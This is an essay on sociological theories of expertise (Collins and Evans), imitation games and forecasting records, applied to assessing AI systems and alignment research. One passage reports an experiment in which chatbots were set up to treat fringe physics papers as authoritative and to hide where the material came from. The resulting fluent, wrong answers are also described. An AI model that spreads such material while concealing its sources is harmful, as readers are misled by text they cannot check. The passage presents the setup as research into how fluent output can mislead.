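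In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) reproduce part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, whose detectors are four kilometers long. Barish said that a 40-meter prototype had already reduced noise to roughly the level the large detectors needed, and that their extra length would do the rest. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Collins then asked whether the new arrangement might add noise. Barish agreed that it might, but thought that hard work would deal with it. Collins did not conclude that he should have a say in running LIGO. Barish had to act on his judgment and answer for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought.

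### What people can learn by reading

Collins and Evans place three lesser kinds of knowledge below these two.

| Kind of knowledge | What it allows a person to do | How people acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Repeat a fact | From any short explanation |
| Popular understanding | Explain the main ideas of settled science | From popular books and journalism |
| Primary source knowledge | Follow the field's technical papers | By reading journals, without contact with specialists |
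| Interactional expertise | Discuss the field's work and judge it | Through long immersion in specialists' conversation |
| Contributory expertise | Do the work | By working and talking with specialists |

Beer-mat knowledge is of little practical use. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, gives the example that knowing how the bishop moves does not make anyone a chess player. The most important division in the table comes after primary source knowledge, which a determined reader with a general education can acquire alone. The last two kinds also require tacit knowledge, which specialists learn from one another and mostly haven't written down.

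In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to look online for the scientific literature on AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. They would have found papers describing the drug as dangerous, some by scientists who had once led the field, without learning that specialists no longer took those papers seriously. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) repeats an estimate that 10,000 avoidable deaths followed.

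### Language without practice

The idea that talk alone can teach so much conflicts with a common view in philosophy that people understand an activity by taking part in it. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins agrees that a society of lions would not have our concept of a chair, because lions' knees don't bend as ours do. But he thinks a talking lion cub raised among people could learn to recognize chairs from conversation. A group needs both practice and language to develop its concepts, but an individual can then learn them from the language alone. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle.

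Collins and Evans's original evidence was Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. They admit that her case is weak evidence, because Sacks was not studying this question. Philosophers also replied that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, which may have been enough for her to understand how other people move through the world.

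The *strong interactional hypothesis* extends the separation principle to its limit. It holds that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise can become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, whose results surprised them. They now think it needs some modification because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

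The hypothesis is hard to refute or confirm, because a defender can blame a failed test on too little time with specialists, and a critic can say that anyone who passed must have picked up some practice along the way. Even a weaker version matters to an employer or a regulator. If years of conversation can bring a person close to a practitioner's fluency, an interviewer will be able to tell who has spent time with specialists much better than who can do the work.

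### Managers, reviewers and critics

Fluency is still valuable because much of science depends on it. A physicist working on gravitational waves learns one or two practical jobs, such as hanging mirrors, and relies on talk to fit that work together with everyone else's. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, adds that a project's managers must choose between technologies they have never worked on, and reviewers often judge methods they have never used. He sat in on committees that made technical decisions about gravitational-wave research, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation. The members discussed the results of other people's experiments and calculations, and did none themselves during the meetings.

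In Physics World's *spot the physicist*, a reviewer of Collins and Evans's work disagreed with them about peer review, arguing that a physicist from another specialty would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a fluent sociologist. Which of them would do better probably depends on what is wrong with the paper. The physicist is more likely to catch a bad calculation, and the sociologist to know that the specialists rejected the same argument years ago. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) concede that peer reviewers do not fit the distinction neatly, since they mainly use interactional expertise but clearly contribute to the field.

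Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that Collins and Evans set the standard too high. The 2002 definition required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists and analyze their field sociologically. Later work increasingly emphasized whether a person could pass for a specialist in conversation. Plaisance and Kennedy think this emphasis excludes people whose value lies in not sounding like specialists, such as members of a community that the research affects.

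Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass such a test, but that people who claim interactional expertise should ask themselves which questions they would get wrong. They also want a definition that can exclude people. Some parents who saw signs of autism in their children soon after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination campaigned against the vaccine. They had strong views and a great deal at stake, but that didn't give them the technical understanding to judge whether the vaccine was the cause. Collins and Evans argue that outsiders who do help usually bring a different contributory expertise, as sheep farmers did when scientists were working out how to manage flocks on radioactive pasture.

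This reply is persuasive about who should judge a technical claim. But Plaisance and Kennedy are mostly asking who should take part in the discussion, and a person can raise a good question without being able to judge the answer.

Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, criticizes inconsistencies and vagueness in both concepts, and argues that students can gain a basic interactional expertise from written sources and teaching assistants, with little contact with leading researchers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, accept that students can learn techniques and follow some of what specialists say this way. But they deny that this makes students fluent, because fluency includes knowing which papers are relevant and which are out of date.

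### Knowing whom to ignore

This last skill, called *domain-specific discrimination*, is judging the people in one's field and using those judgments to decide which technical claims to believe. Gravitational-wave scientists told Collins that they considered whether they had worked with an experimenter before, the experimenter's past failures, inside information and even nationality. They use such criteria, some of which look like prejudices, because nobody has time to check every claim. One physicist mentioned a folder of about 800 unread papers that had all looked worth reading.

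Joseph Weber founded the search for gravitational waves, but by about 1975 most of his colleagues had stopped believing his claims to have detected them. In 1996 he and a co-author published a paper that linked his detections with bursts of gamma rays from space. The result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right. When Collins asked around in the field a few years later, he found no one who had read the paper.

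An outside reader would have seen nothing wrong with Weber's paper, and a screening program did not flag it when Collins and colleagues ran the paper through it. The physics archive arXiv uses this program to compare the vocabulary and style of new submissions with those of papers it has already accepted. Over one year, the program flagged 88 percent of the physics papers that human moderators went on to reject, excluding those it could not process.

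Citation counts are not much better. Weber's paper had eight citations by August 2015, three of them from Collins's discussions of how everyone had ignored it. But many sound papers have none, and the retracted 1998 paper that started the vaccine scare had more than 2,000. This complicates attempts to measure the same skill in AI systems. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which tests how well language models judge research, selects its papers with an index calculated from bibliographic databases, which record citations, authors and abstracts, but not what specialists say to each other about a paper.

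To find out how specialists decide what to ignore, Collins sent another paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists. Its author, whom he calls John Clapham, worked in a university physics department and argued that LIGO could never detect anything because the light in its detectors travels through a vacuum. Collins reports in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that ten physicists replied. One called the paper "professionally done", but none intended to study it further. Only one claimed to be able to dismiss it on purely technical grounds.

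Collins drew up eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. He then asked which of the reasons he could have used himself, since after decades among these physicists he was better placed than almost any other outsider.

| Reason for setting the paper aside | Could Collins have used it? |
|---|---|
| Training had taught the physicists what deserves attention | No |
| The style was subtly wrong | No |
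| They had never heard of the journal | No, because he did not know which journals a physicist should have heard of |
| They had never heard of the author | No, for a similar reason |
| They had never come across this article or others like it by the author | No, for a similar reason |
| The author had achieved little in science | No, because he lacked a physicist's standard of achievement |
| The journal's authors were a small group who mostly cited themselves and each other | Perhaps, but he cited himself about as often |
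| Physicists had stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously long ago | Yes |

An experienced physicist from another specialty looked Clapham up online and also found no obvious warning signs, but arXiv's program would have flagged this paper. So an author who does not write like a member of the field can be identified from the text. But Weber did write like a member, and his paper contained no sign that his colleagues had stopped believing him.

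The physicists knew they might be ignoring what one of them called "an unknown Einstein". LIGO supported their judgment in this case when it detected gravitational waves in 2015 with light traveling through a vacuum. Their agreement also made the skill worth learning, since anyone who spent enough time with them would have learned to ignore the same papers. In a divided field, what newcomers learn to ignore depends on which specialists they spend time with. After ten years with alignment researchers who study the theory of agents, a newcomer would probably skip many papers that researchers who train current models consider essential. Each group would regard its own choices as good judgment, and Collins's method of asking specialists would confirm both.

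### What language models miss

Collins and Thorne (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that new scientific knowledge first takes shape in conversation within small groups, and that people write it down only later. When scientists first built the TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser, those who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down above the laser, and theirs could work. This kept a connecting wire short, but people could follow the habit without knowing why it helped, and the explanation became widely known only later.

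Language models learn mainly from text, so on this account they miss an idea's newest stage. They should be most reliable where specialists have agreed and written down their conclusions, and least reliable in the youngest fields. Collins and Thorne also think models seem to get cleverer largely because people keep writing down solutions for them to absorb.

Collins and Thorne tested this in April 2025 with a variation on a famous puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models they tried recommended swapping without considering whether the contestant would prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers they counted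 did consider it.

The models in this test are now well out of date, and the puzzle has little to do with scientific research. Collins and Thorne also predicted that later models would solve it after people had discussed it online. That may be true, but it lets them attribute a model's failure to a lack of understanding and its later success to those discussions. A better test would be a problem that nobody had solved.

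Many such tests came from mathematics in 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. These proofs are contributions by any ordinary standard. They refute Collins and Thorne's claims that language models fail as soon as they face kinds of questions people have not already written about, and that models are good at searching the literature but not at original thought.

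Collins and Thorne allow an exception for "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and expect computers to contribute there. Mathematics fits this description in one respect, since mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that hypernormal science is limited only by time and resources and doesn't need creativity, which is a strange description of problems that defeated leading mathematicians for decades. If a field is classified as hypernormal whenever AI succeeds in it, the theory can't predict where AI will succeed.

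The argument is stronger where it concerns judging other people's claims. A computer can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or whether specialists respect the author, so none of Collins's eight reasons matters there. Mathematicians had also chosen the problems and agreed they were important long before AI solved them. A young field has neither automatic checking nor agreed problems. Its researchers still have to decide which questions to ask and which untested ideas to pursue, and they settle much of this in conversations that no model has read. The mathematical results therefore do not show that a model can tell which half-formed ideas in alignment research deserve another year's work.

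They do not show that it can't, either, and a lack of access to conversation may be temporary. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of spoken discussion, and a developer could give a model its researchers' messages and meeting transcripts. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed in an expert community might learn from its talk, but they think it would first need something like a scientist's general training, which Collins himself lacked after 45 years among physicists. They also warn that models which absorbed talk from everywhere would lose the boundaries that expert groups use to keep out bad ideas. A model that learned only from one company's researchers would have that company's boundaries.

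### What counts as a contribution

Contributory expertise is the ability to contribute to a field, so identifying it requires some idea of what a contribution is. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte report Goddiksen's suggestion that contributions should lead to progress in the field. This is close to what an outsider wants to know, but Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject it because philosophers have never agreed on what scientific progress is. They add that rival specialists often accuse each other of damaging the field, even when both are experts.

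Goddiksen also suggested that contributory experts should be able to do work that qualifies them as authors of scientific papers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte find this suggestion more promising. In laboratories that study past climates, for example, technicians who wash sediment samples do not become authors, while people who interpret the data do. Authorship is easy to check, but it depends on who runs the journals. Clapham had published his paper in a physics journal and posted more than 50 others on arXiv. People who reject relativity have their own journals, which look normal to outsiders.

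Collins avoids both problems by defining expertise as mastery of what a group knows and does, whether or not its beliefs are true. He says a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. This definition suits a sociologist. Collins explains in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups* that the sociologist's method is to ask why scientists come to believe something without considering whether it is true. But expertise in this sense is not the objective expertise that Goldman defined, and it isn't what a regulator needs. An AI system that designed and ran alignment experiments as well as specialists do would have what Collins calls contributory expertise, even if those experiments revealed nothing about the systems people worry about most.

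Some contributions are valuable whichever school of thought is right. If an AI system writes software that rival groups all use, or proves a theorem that one of them needs, people can recognize the value of its work without first agreeing on what counts as progress. Collins, Evans and Weinel call such work a deliverable. Someone from outside a field can supply it without understanding what it is for, because the field's own experts take responsibility for fitting it into their research. A long record of deliverables is good evidence of skill in programming or mathematics, but the system's users will have made the judgments about alignment themselves.

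Whether other work counts as a contribution depends on how people define the problem. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists studying contaminated pasture in Cumbria, in northwest England, treated the contamination as a question about radioactive decay, soil and plants, so the farmers' knowledge of sheep seemed irrelevant. It became relevant once the question was how to farm sheep on that land. The schools of alignment research also define their problem differently from one another, so their members will recognize different contributors. Collins, Evans and Weinel would have experts in the field define a technical problem, together with social scientists who understand how such groups work. That approach could have included the sheep farmers, but in alignment research somebody would first have to decide which experts to ask.

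## Imitation games as tests of expertise

If people can learn a field's language without doing its work, as Collins and Evans argue, a conversation should show how well someone has learned it. They test this with the *imitation game*, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. The name comes from a parlor game in which a man and a woman answered questions in writing and the other players guessed which was the woman. Alan Turing based his 1950 test of machine intelligence on that game. Collins and Evans use their version to find out whether people imitate a group better when they have spent a lot of time talking with its members.

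### How the game works

The judge normally belongs to the group that the pretender is imitating. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which three people sit apart and exchange text messages. The judge makes up the questions, typically six to eight. The genuine member answers naturally, and the pretender tries to answer as a member would. The judge then decides who is who, says how confident they are and explains why.

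Researchers often run the game in both directions. In one version, a sighted person pretends to be blind and a blind judge asks the questions. In the other, a blind person pretends to be sighted and a sighted judge asks the questions. Collins and Evans expected blind people to be better at pretending, because they spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk with blind people.

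Games about technical subjects need extra rules. Collins and Evans explain that when Collins played as a physicist, the judges could not ask for calculations or ask about personal matters, such as who had supervised his PhD. Someone also edited the answers to remove obvious marks of style. Without these rules, a judge could spot a sociologist without learning anything about his grasp of the field.

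The ban on mathematics also keeps the game from testing much of what a physicist can do. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. Collins and Evans answer that physicists don't calculate when they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals. That is a fair defense of the game as a test of whether someone could follow such a meeting and speak sensibly in it, but a person could pass without being able to analyze any of the data discussed.

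### Color, pitch and sight

In the best-known of the early experiments at Cardiff University, judges could not distinguish color-blind people from people with normal color vision. Collins's team thought this was because color-blind people spend their lives immersed in other people's talk about color, according to a passage in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The team also tested people with perfect pitch, who can name a note without hearing another. They have always lived among people who lack the ability, so if this explanation is right, they should find it easier to pretend they lack it than other people find it to pretend they have it. Collins implies that they did.

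For the games about blindness, Collins gives success rates of 86 percent for blind people passing as sighted and 13 percent for sighted people passing as blind. The first figure presumably measures how close the judges' accuracy was to chance, since judges choosing at random between two people would be fooled only about half the time.

A critic in American Scientist objected that color vision is a normal capacity, not an expertise. The objection is reasonable, but it does not affect the main finding that people can talk convincingly about an experience they have never had.

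Two other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, argued that the game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Color-blind people know, for example, that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can ask a question that exposes a pretender at once, while people with normal color vision have no such question ready. Collins and Evans (2016) agree in their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture*, that the judge and the genuine member affect the result as well as the pretender. They add that a pretender still has to produce plausible answers, and that judges who know what outsiders get wrong must have learned it through conversation.

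Arsal and colleagues changed the game to give every judge the same material. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy intersection, once truthfully and once pretending to be in the other group. One blind participant explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane protect a pedestrian from cars turning left, a detail that most sighted people would never need to learn. The judges read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. They included 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 other sighted people who rarely met anyone blind.

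The table gives each group's sensitivity, a measure of how well judges separated real descriptions from pretended ones, where zero means guessing. The percentages translate this into the accuracy of a judge with no leaning toward either answer. (The actual judges leaned toward calling descriptions genuine.)

| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
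|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

In each column, the judges who belonged to the imitated group did best. The specialists came in between, although their small lead over other sighted people in the first column could have been due to chance. Sighted judges caught blind pretenders more often than they would have by guessing, which the researchers had not predicted, so blind people's imitations were good but not perfect. Some sighted pretenders may have been caught because they wrote less. Their imitations averaged 184 words, while blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338.

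### A sociologist among physicists

Collins first played as a gravitational-wave physicist in the mid-2000s, after about a decade of close contact with the field. A specialist emailed seven technical questions to him and to a real gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Collins (2017) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven of the nine could not tell who was who and the other two picked him as the physicist. Nobody identified him correctly, but people sometimes retell the story as if seven judges had picked him.

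All nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the game made only one comparison, between Collins and one physicist. A physicist who happened to write poor answers that day would have made Collins look better. His second game, in 2015, had more points of comparison. By then he was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge was fading.

A professor of physics at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, such as why a future detector might be built underground and what noise this would reduce. Nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups of markers then scored the 72 answers in random order, on a scale from one (does not know the subject) to four (knows the subject), so the highest possible total for each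 person was 32.

| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Other physicists | Informed social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two informed social scientists | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| A theorist in optics | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| A particle physicist | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

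The specialists scored Collins close to the gravitational-wave physicists and well above everyone else. The three physicists from other fields did surprisingly badly, averaging only two points more than the social scientists, even though one of them had attended seminars on gravitational waves for years and had read papers in the field for review committees. A government that appointed "a physicist" to advise it on a gravitational-wave detector might get very little of the knowledge it needed.

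The numbers are small, and a difference of two points between Collins and the specialists is hard to interpret. The differences between the markers are more useful for judging experts in general. The specialists marked gravitational-wave physicists and informed social scientists ten points apart, and the informed social scientists marked them seven points apart. The other two social scientists, who knew little about the field, read the same answers and gave both groups 19.

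### Choosing the markers

Markers can be confident and wrong, as Collins was on the question about building underground, where he thought he was right and all the physicists were wrong. The question concerned small changes in gravity that disturb a detector's mirrors. Collins believed that these came mainly from wind changing the density of the air, a problem that a shallow tunnel would avoid. Specialists had also thought so around 2000, but by 2011 they had concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were a bigger problem, and avoiding those requires building much deeper. Collins had missed the change and discovered his mistake only after many inquiries.

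He could correct it because the specialists he asked agreed, and everyone knew who the specialists were. In a divided field, asking specialists might produce two different answers. Suppose an AI system, researchers who study the theory of agents, and researchers who train current models all answer eight questions about alignment. Each group of researchers then marks all the answers, out of 32 as before.

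| Who marked the answers | Theorists of agents | Trainers of current models | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists of agents | 27 | 18 | 26 |
| Trainers of current models | 17 | 28 | 18 |

The system passes easily by one school's marks and fails by the other's. The average, 22, reflects neither school's opinion. To prefer one school's marks, a regulator would already have to know which school contains the experts, which the test was supposed to help determine.

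Trusting whichever markers separate the groups most sharply would not help. Collins's marks for the gravitational-wave physicists and the informed social scientists differed by twelve points, two more than the specialists' marks did, although his knowledge was out of date. A wide gap suggests that the markers share a body of knowledge or doctrine, but that doctrine might be false, as astrology is.

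If both schools in such a game gave an answer one point, the regulator could still reasonably conclude that its author didn't know the subject. If the schools gave opposite marks on a question, the regulator could ask each to explain its marks, which might reveal the assumption they disagree about.

### Language models as pretenders

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, with David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, published an early test of this kind in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. Judges then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five given to each question, so guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time.

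Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 percent of the time, while the researchers had expected 80 percent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who were asked to pick out a human philosopher's answer, did little better than guessing, much like the social scientists who marked the physics answers.

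GPT-3 was a weak model by present standards and could not have sustained a philosophical argument over several pages. It still misled specialists about half the time, because writing a few sentences in Dennett's style takes much less ability than Dennett has. Newer models are far more capable, but success at such a short game would be equally poor evidence of their ability.

Style can decide the result even when the judges are trying to identify a human being. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike character, but only 36 percent of the time without that instruction. The model knew the same things in both conditions, which is a good reason to remove marks of style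 when testing an AI system's expertise, as Collins did in his own games.

More demanding questions can reveal gaps that fluent answers hide. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked several models to write up a made-up discovery for a physics journal, a LIGO detection involving a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models identified this problem. None identified that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low.

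The instruction was to write the paper, not to check the finding, so some models may have detected the error and written the paper anyway. Newer models might also do better. But a question with a false premise is still a useful test of expertise, because someone who has learned only how papers in a field sound has no reason to object to the premise.

### A chatbot supplied with fringe physics

The main experiment in the same paper used viXra, an online archive that accepts physics papers rejecting mainstream views. Two physicists selected ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. This took about ten hours for each subject. The physicists' colleagues then set up two chatbots based on GPT-5.1 by uploading the papers, without retraining the model. They instructed the chatbots to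 treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead readers back to viXra.

The physicists asked these chatbots and ordinary ChatGPT eleven questions, and two experts marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT received between 6 and 10 for each answer, and the fringe chatbots between 0 and 2. When asked whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves, for example, one fringe chatbot answered that LIGO had recorded real signals but that they were not ripples in space and time.

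The same model wrote the good answers and the bad ones, and both were fluent, so readers couldn't use fluency to tell them apart. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that ordinary readers would notice the difference, and say that the non-physicists among them could not have done so without help, but they didn't test this on readers. The physicists who chose the fringe papers also knew what to expect from the chatbots when they marked the answers, though it is hard to believe that this explains a gap of at least four points on every question.

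Even a reader who knew no physics might have noticed something wrong with some of the answers. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the chatbot offered about ten explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in space and time, and vibrations in a lattice. It presented them as support for one conclusion, but they describe quite different mechanisms, and a careful reader could wonder how all of them could be the source of the same number. That check works only when the sources contradict one another. If the chatbot had drawn on ten papers from one disciplined school of thought, its answer would have been more consistent, and a reader would have had even less reason to doubt it.

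The experiment also suggests a risk in letting a school's own members judge expertise. If the viXra writers had marked the answers, the fringe chatbots might well have scored highest. Physicists could reject those marks because they have detectors and decades of tested predictions. Alignment researchers who disagree about far more capable AI systems have much less evidence to cite.

### Passing as a member of a rival school

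In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of the game for political opponents, which he called the ideological Turing test. He was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining a group of liberals with doctorates in social science and answering questions from liberal readers, who would vote on which member of the group was not really a liberal. Krugman could then try to pass as a libertarian.

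Two schools of alignment research could test each other with an imitation game. A researcher who trains current models would answer questions as a theorist of agents would, and theorists of agents would judge the answers. A theorist would then try to pass as a researcher who trains models, with those researchers as judges. The schools would not have to agree on what counts as progress, because each would judge only whether someone had represented its own views correctly. An outsider could run the test and count the results without understanding the answers.

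A critic who fails the test has probably misunderstood the view they reject, so an outsider has good reason to discount that criticism. Passing shows that the critic at least knows what the other side thinks. Caplan also concluded that if people who can explain a position correctly still tend to reject it, the position is less likely to be right. This inference is plausible if they studied both sides before choosing, but much weaker if they joined one school as students and later learned the other's arguments to answer them.

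The school with the better pretenders is also not necessarily right. Blind people imitate sighted people well in these games because they hear them talk every day, so one group can be better at pretending even when neither is mistaken about anything. *Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) reports that in Collins's early trials, straight students at Cardiff passed as gay much more successfully than non-churchgoers passed as Christians. That difference may reflect whom the students knew, and it isn't evidence about whether Christianity is true. Members of a small school of alignment research may likewise be good at imitating a large one only because they read its papers and work in its offices.

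An AI system might pass this test more easily than any researcher, since it has learned from both schools' writing and has no loyalty to either. That would help a novice, who could ask it for each school's best reply to the other. But Caplan's further conclusion would not apply, because a system that can argue for either school has not necessarily weighed them and chosen. If the novice then asked which school was right, the answer might depend mostly on whose judgments the developer used to train it.

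### What a pass would be worth

An AI system that passed a demanding imitation game would have shown that it could discuss a field as its members do. A pass would be more impressive if the questions concerned work that specialists had discussed but not yet published. Such a pass would also count against Collins and Thorne's view that models miss the newest stage of science because it takes place in conversation. The ability to discuss a field could by itself make a system useful to researchers, who might, for example, use it to explain one group's work to another.

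Passing an imitation game would be much weaker evidence that an AI system could do the research. People generally become this fluent only by spending years among specialists, and most of those people are being trained to do the work, so an employer can reasonably take fluency as a sign of other skills. Collins was a rare exception, and the judges knew about him. A language model learns to talk in a field's style from text, and may do so long before it can design a good experiment. Interviews are informative about people because talk and skill usually go together, but that connection would have to be established separately for AI systems.

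A competent system could also fail an imitation game. Judges might recognize it because it answered in too much detail or knew more than any one specialist could. A test that doesn't require imitation makes more sense for finding out whether the system's answers are right. Markers could score the answers without knowing who wrote them, the questions could include calculations and false premises, and the results could show the marks from each school of thought separately. This would be an ordinary examination for questions with checkable answers, while for questions that divide the schools it would measure how far the system had satisfied each of them.

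## Forecasting records as a substitute credential

A forecast doesn't need graders, unlike an exam on disputed questions. If a researcher says in January that no AI system will pass a certain test by December, people from every school of thought can see in December whether one did. To rate researchers whose deepest claims nobody can check yet, an outsider could ask them for many predictions that events will soon settle, score the predictions, and use the scores as a *proxy credential*, a measurable achievement that stands in for an ability nobody can measure directly.

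### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters usually give each event a probability between 0 and 1. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster's rating is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

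Forecasters can expect the best score by reporting their real opinion rather than exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who says 0.9 can expect a worse 0.25.

Forecasters use *calibration* in a different sense from Kitcher's. They call a forecaster calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, as they do for weather forecasters. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose Rosa and Tom forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Rosa gives every event 50 percent. Tom gives 80 percent to five events, four of which happen, and 20 percent to the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Tom's score of 0.16 is better than Rosa's 0.25 because only he distinguished the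 likely events from the unlikely ones.

### How many questions it takes

Differences between good forecasters are usually much smaller than that. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√*n*. An average difference of 0.02 reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, when:

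*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 19.6² ≈ 384

A researcher who settled 20 such questions a year would need 19 years. Even then, the better forecaster would have about an even chance of showing a significant lead, because the observed difference will fall below 0.02 half the time by chance. Raising the odds of a significant lead to 80 percent takes about 784 questions.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about AI rarely are, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI improves in general. The formula that Kohli applied to panels of AI judges works here too. If the differences in score had an average correlation of only 0.01, 384 questions would provide as much information as about 80 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 100.

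A small lead in a forecasting contest can be weak evidence of greater skill. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 percent of the time.

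Records are also hard to compare when people choose their own questions. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who works only on extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a weaker colleague. A fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions, which few researchers have done.

Huang's main result is that even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. In a computer simulation, scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, revises their beliefs, some more accurately than others, and predicts the next toss. All of them can see each other's full records. In one version the scientists only rate each other. In the other they also partly adopt the opinions of those with the best records. The second community ended up with less accurate beliefs and was worse at recognizing its most accurate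 members, because it converged too early on a few people's opinions. An early lead can be luck, and once other scientists have copied the leaders, the copiers' predictions no longer provide an independent comparison. A field that wanted to use forecasting records would do well to collect everyone's forecasts before publishing any of them.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The best-known study of expert forecasts began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts fundamentally disagreed about how the cold war was going. This raised the question of what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected predictions for about two decades, and *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyzes some 82,000 of them from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone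 who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

Experts on the left and right had similar forecasting records, so accuracy did not show which political outlook was right. How people thought mattered more, and those who combined several ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This is a reason to be cautious about schools of thought, but an outsider can't use it to decide which one to believe.

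In later tournaments, some people consistently forecast better than others. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency had thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and conflicts, most of them less than a year away. Tetlock's team called the most accurate 2 percent *superforecasters*. About 70 percent of them kept that status the following year, far more than luck would explain.

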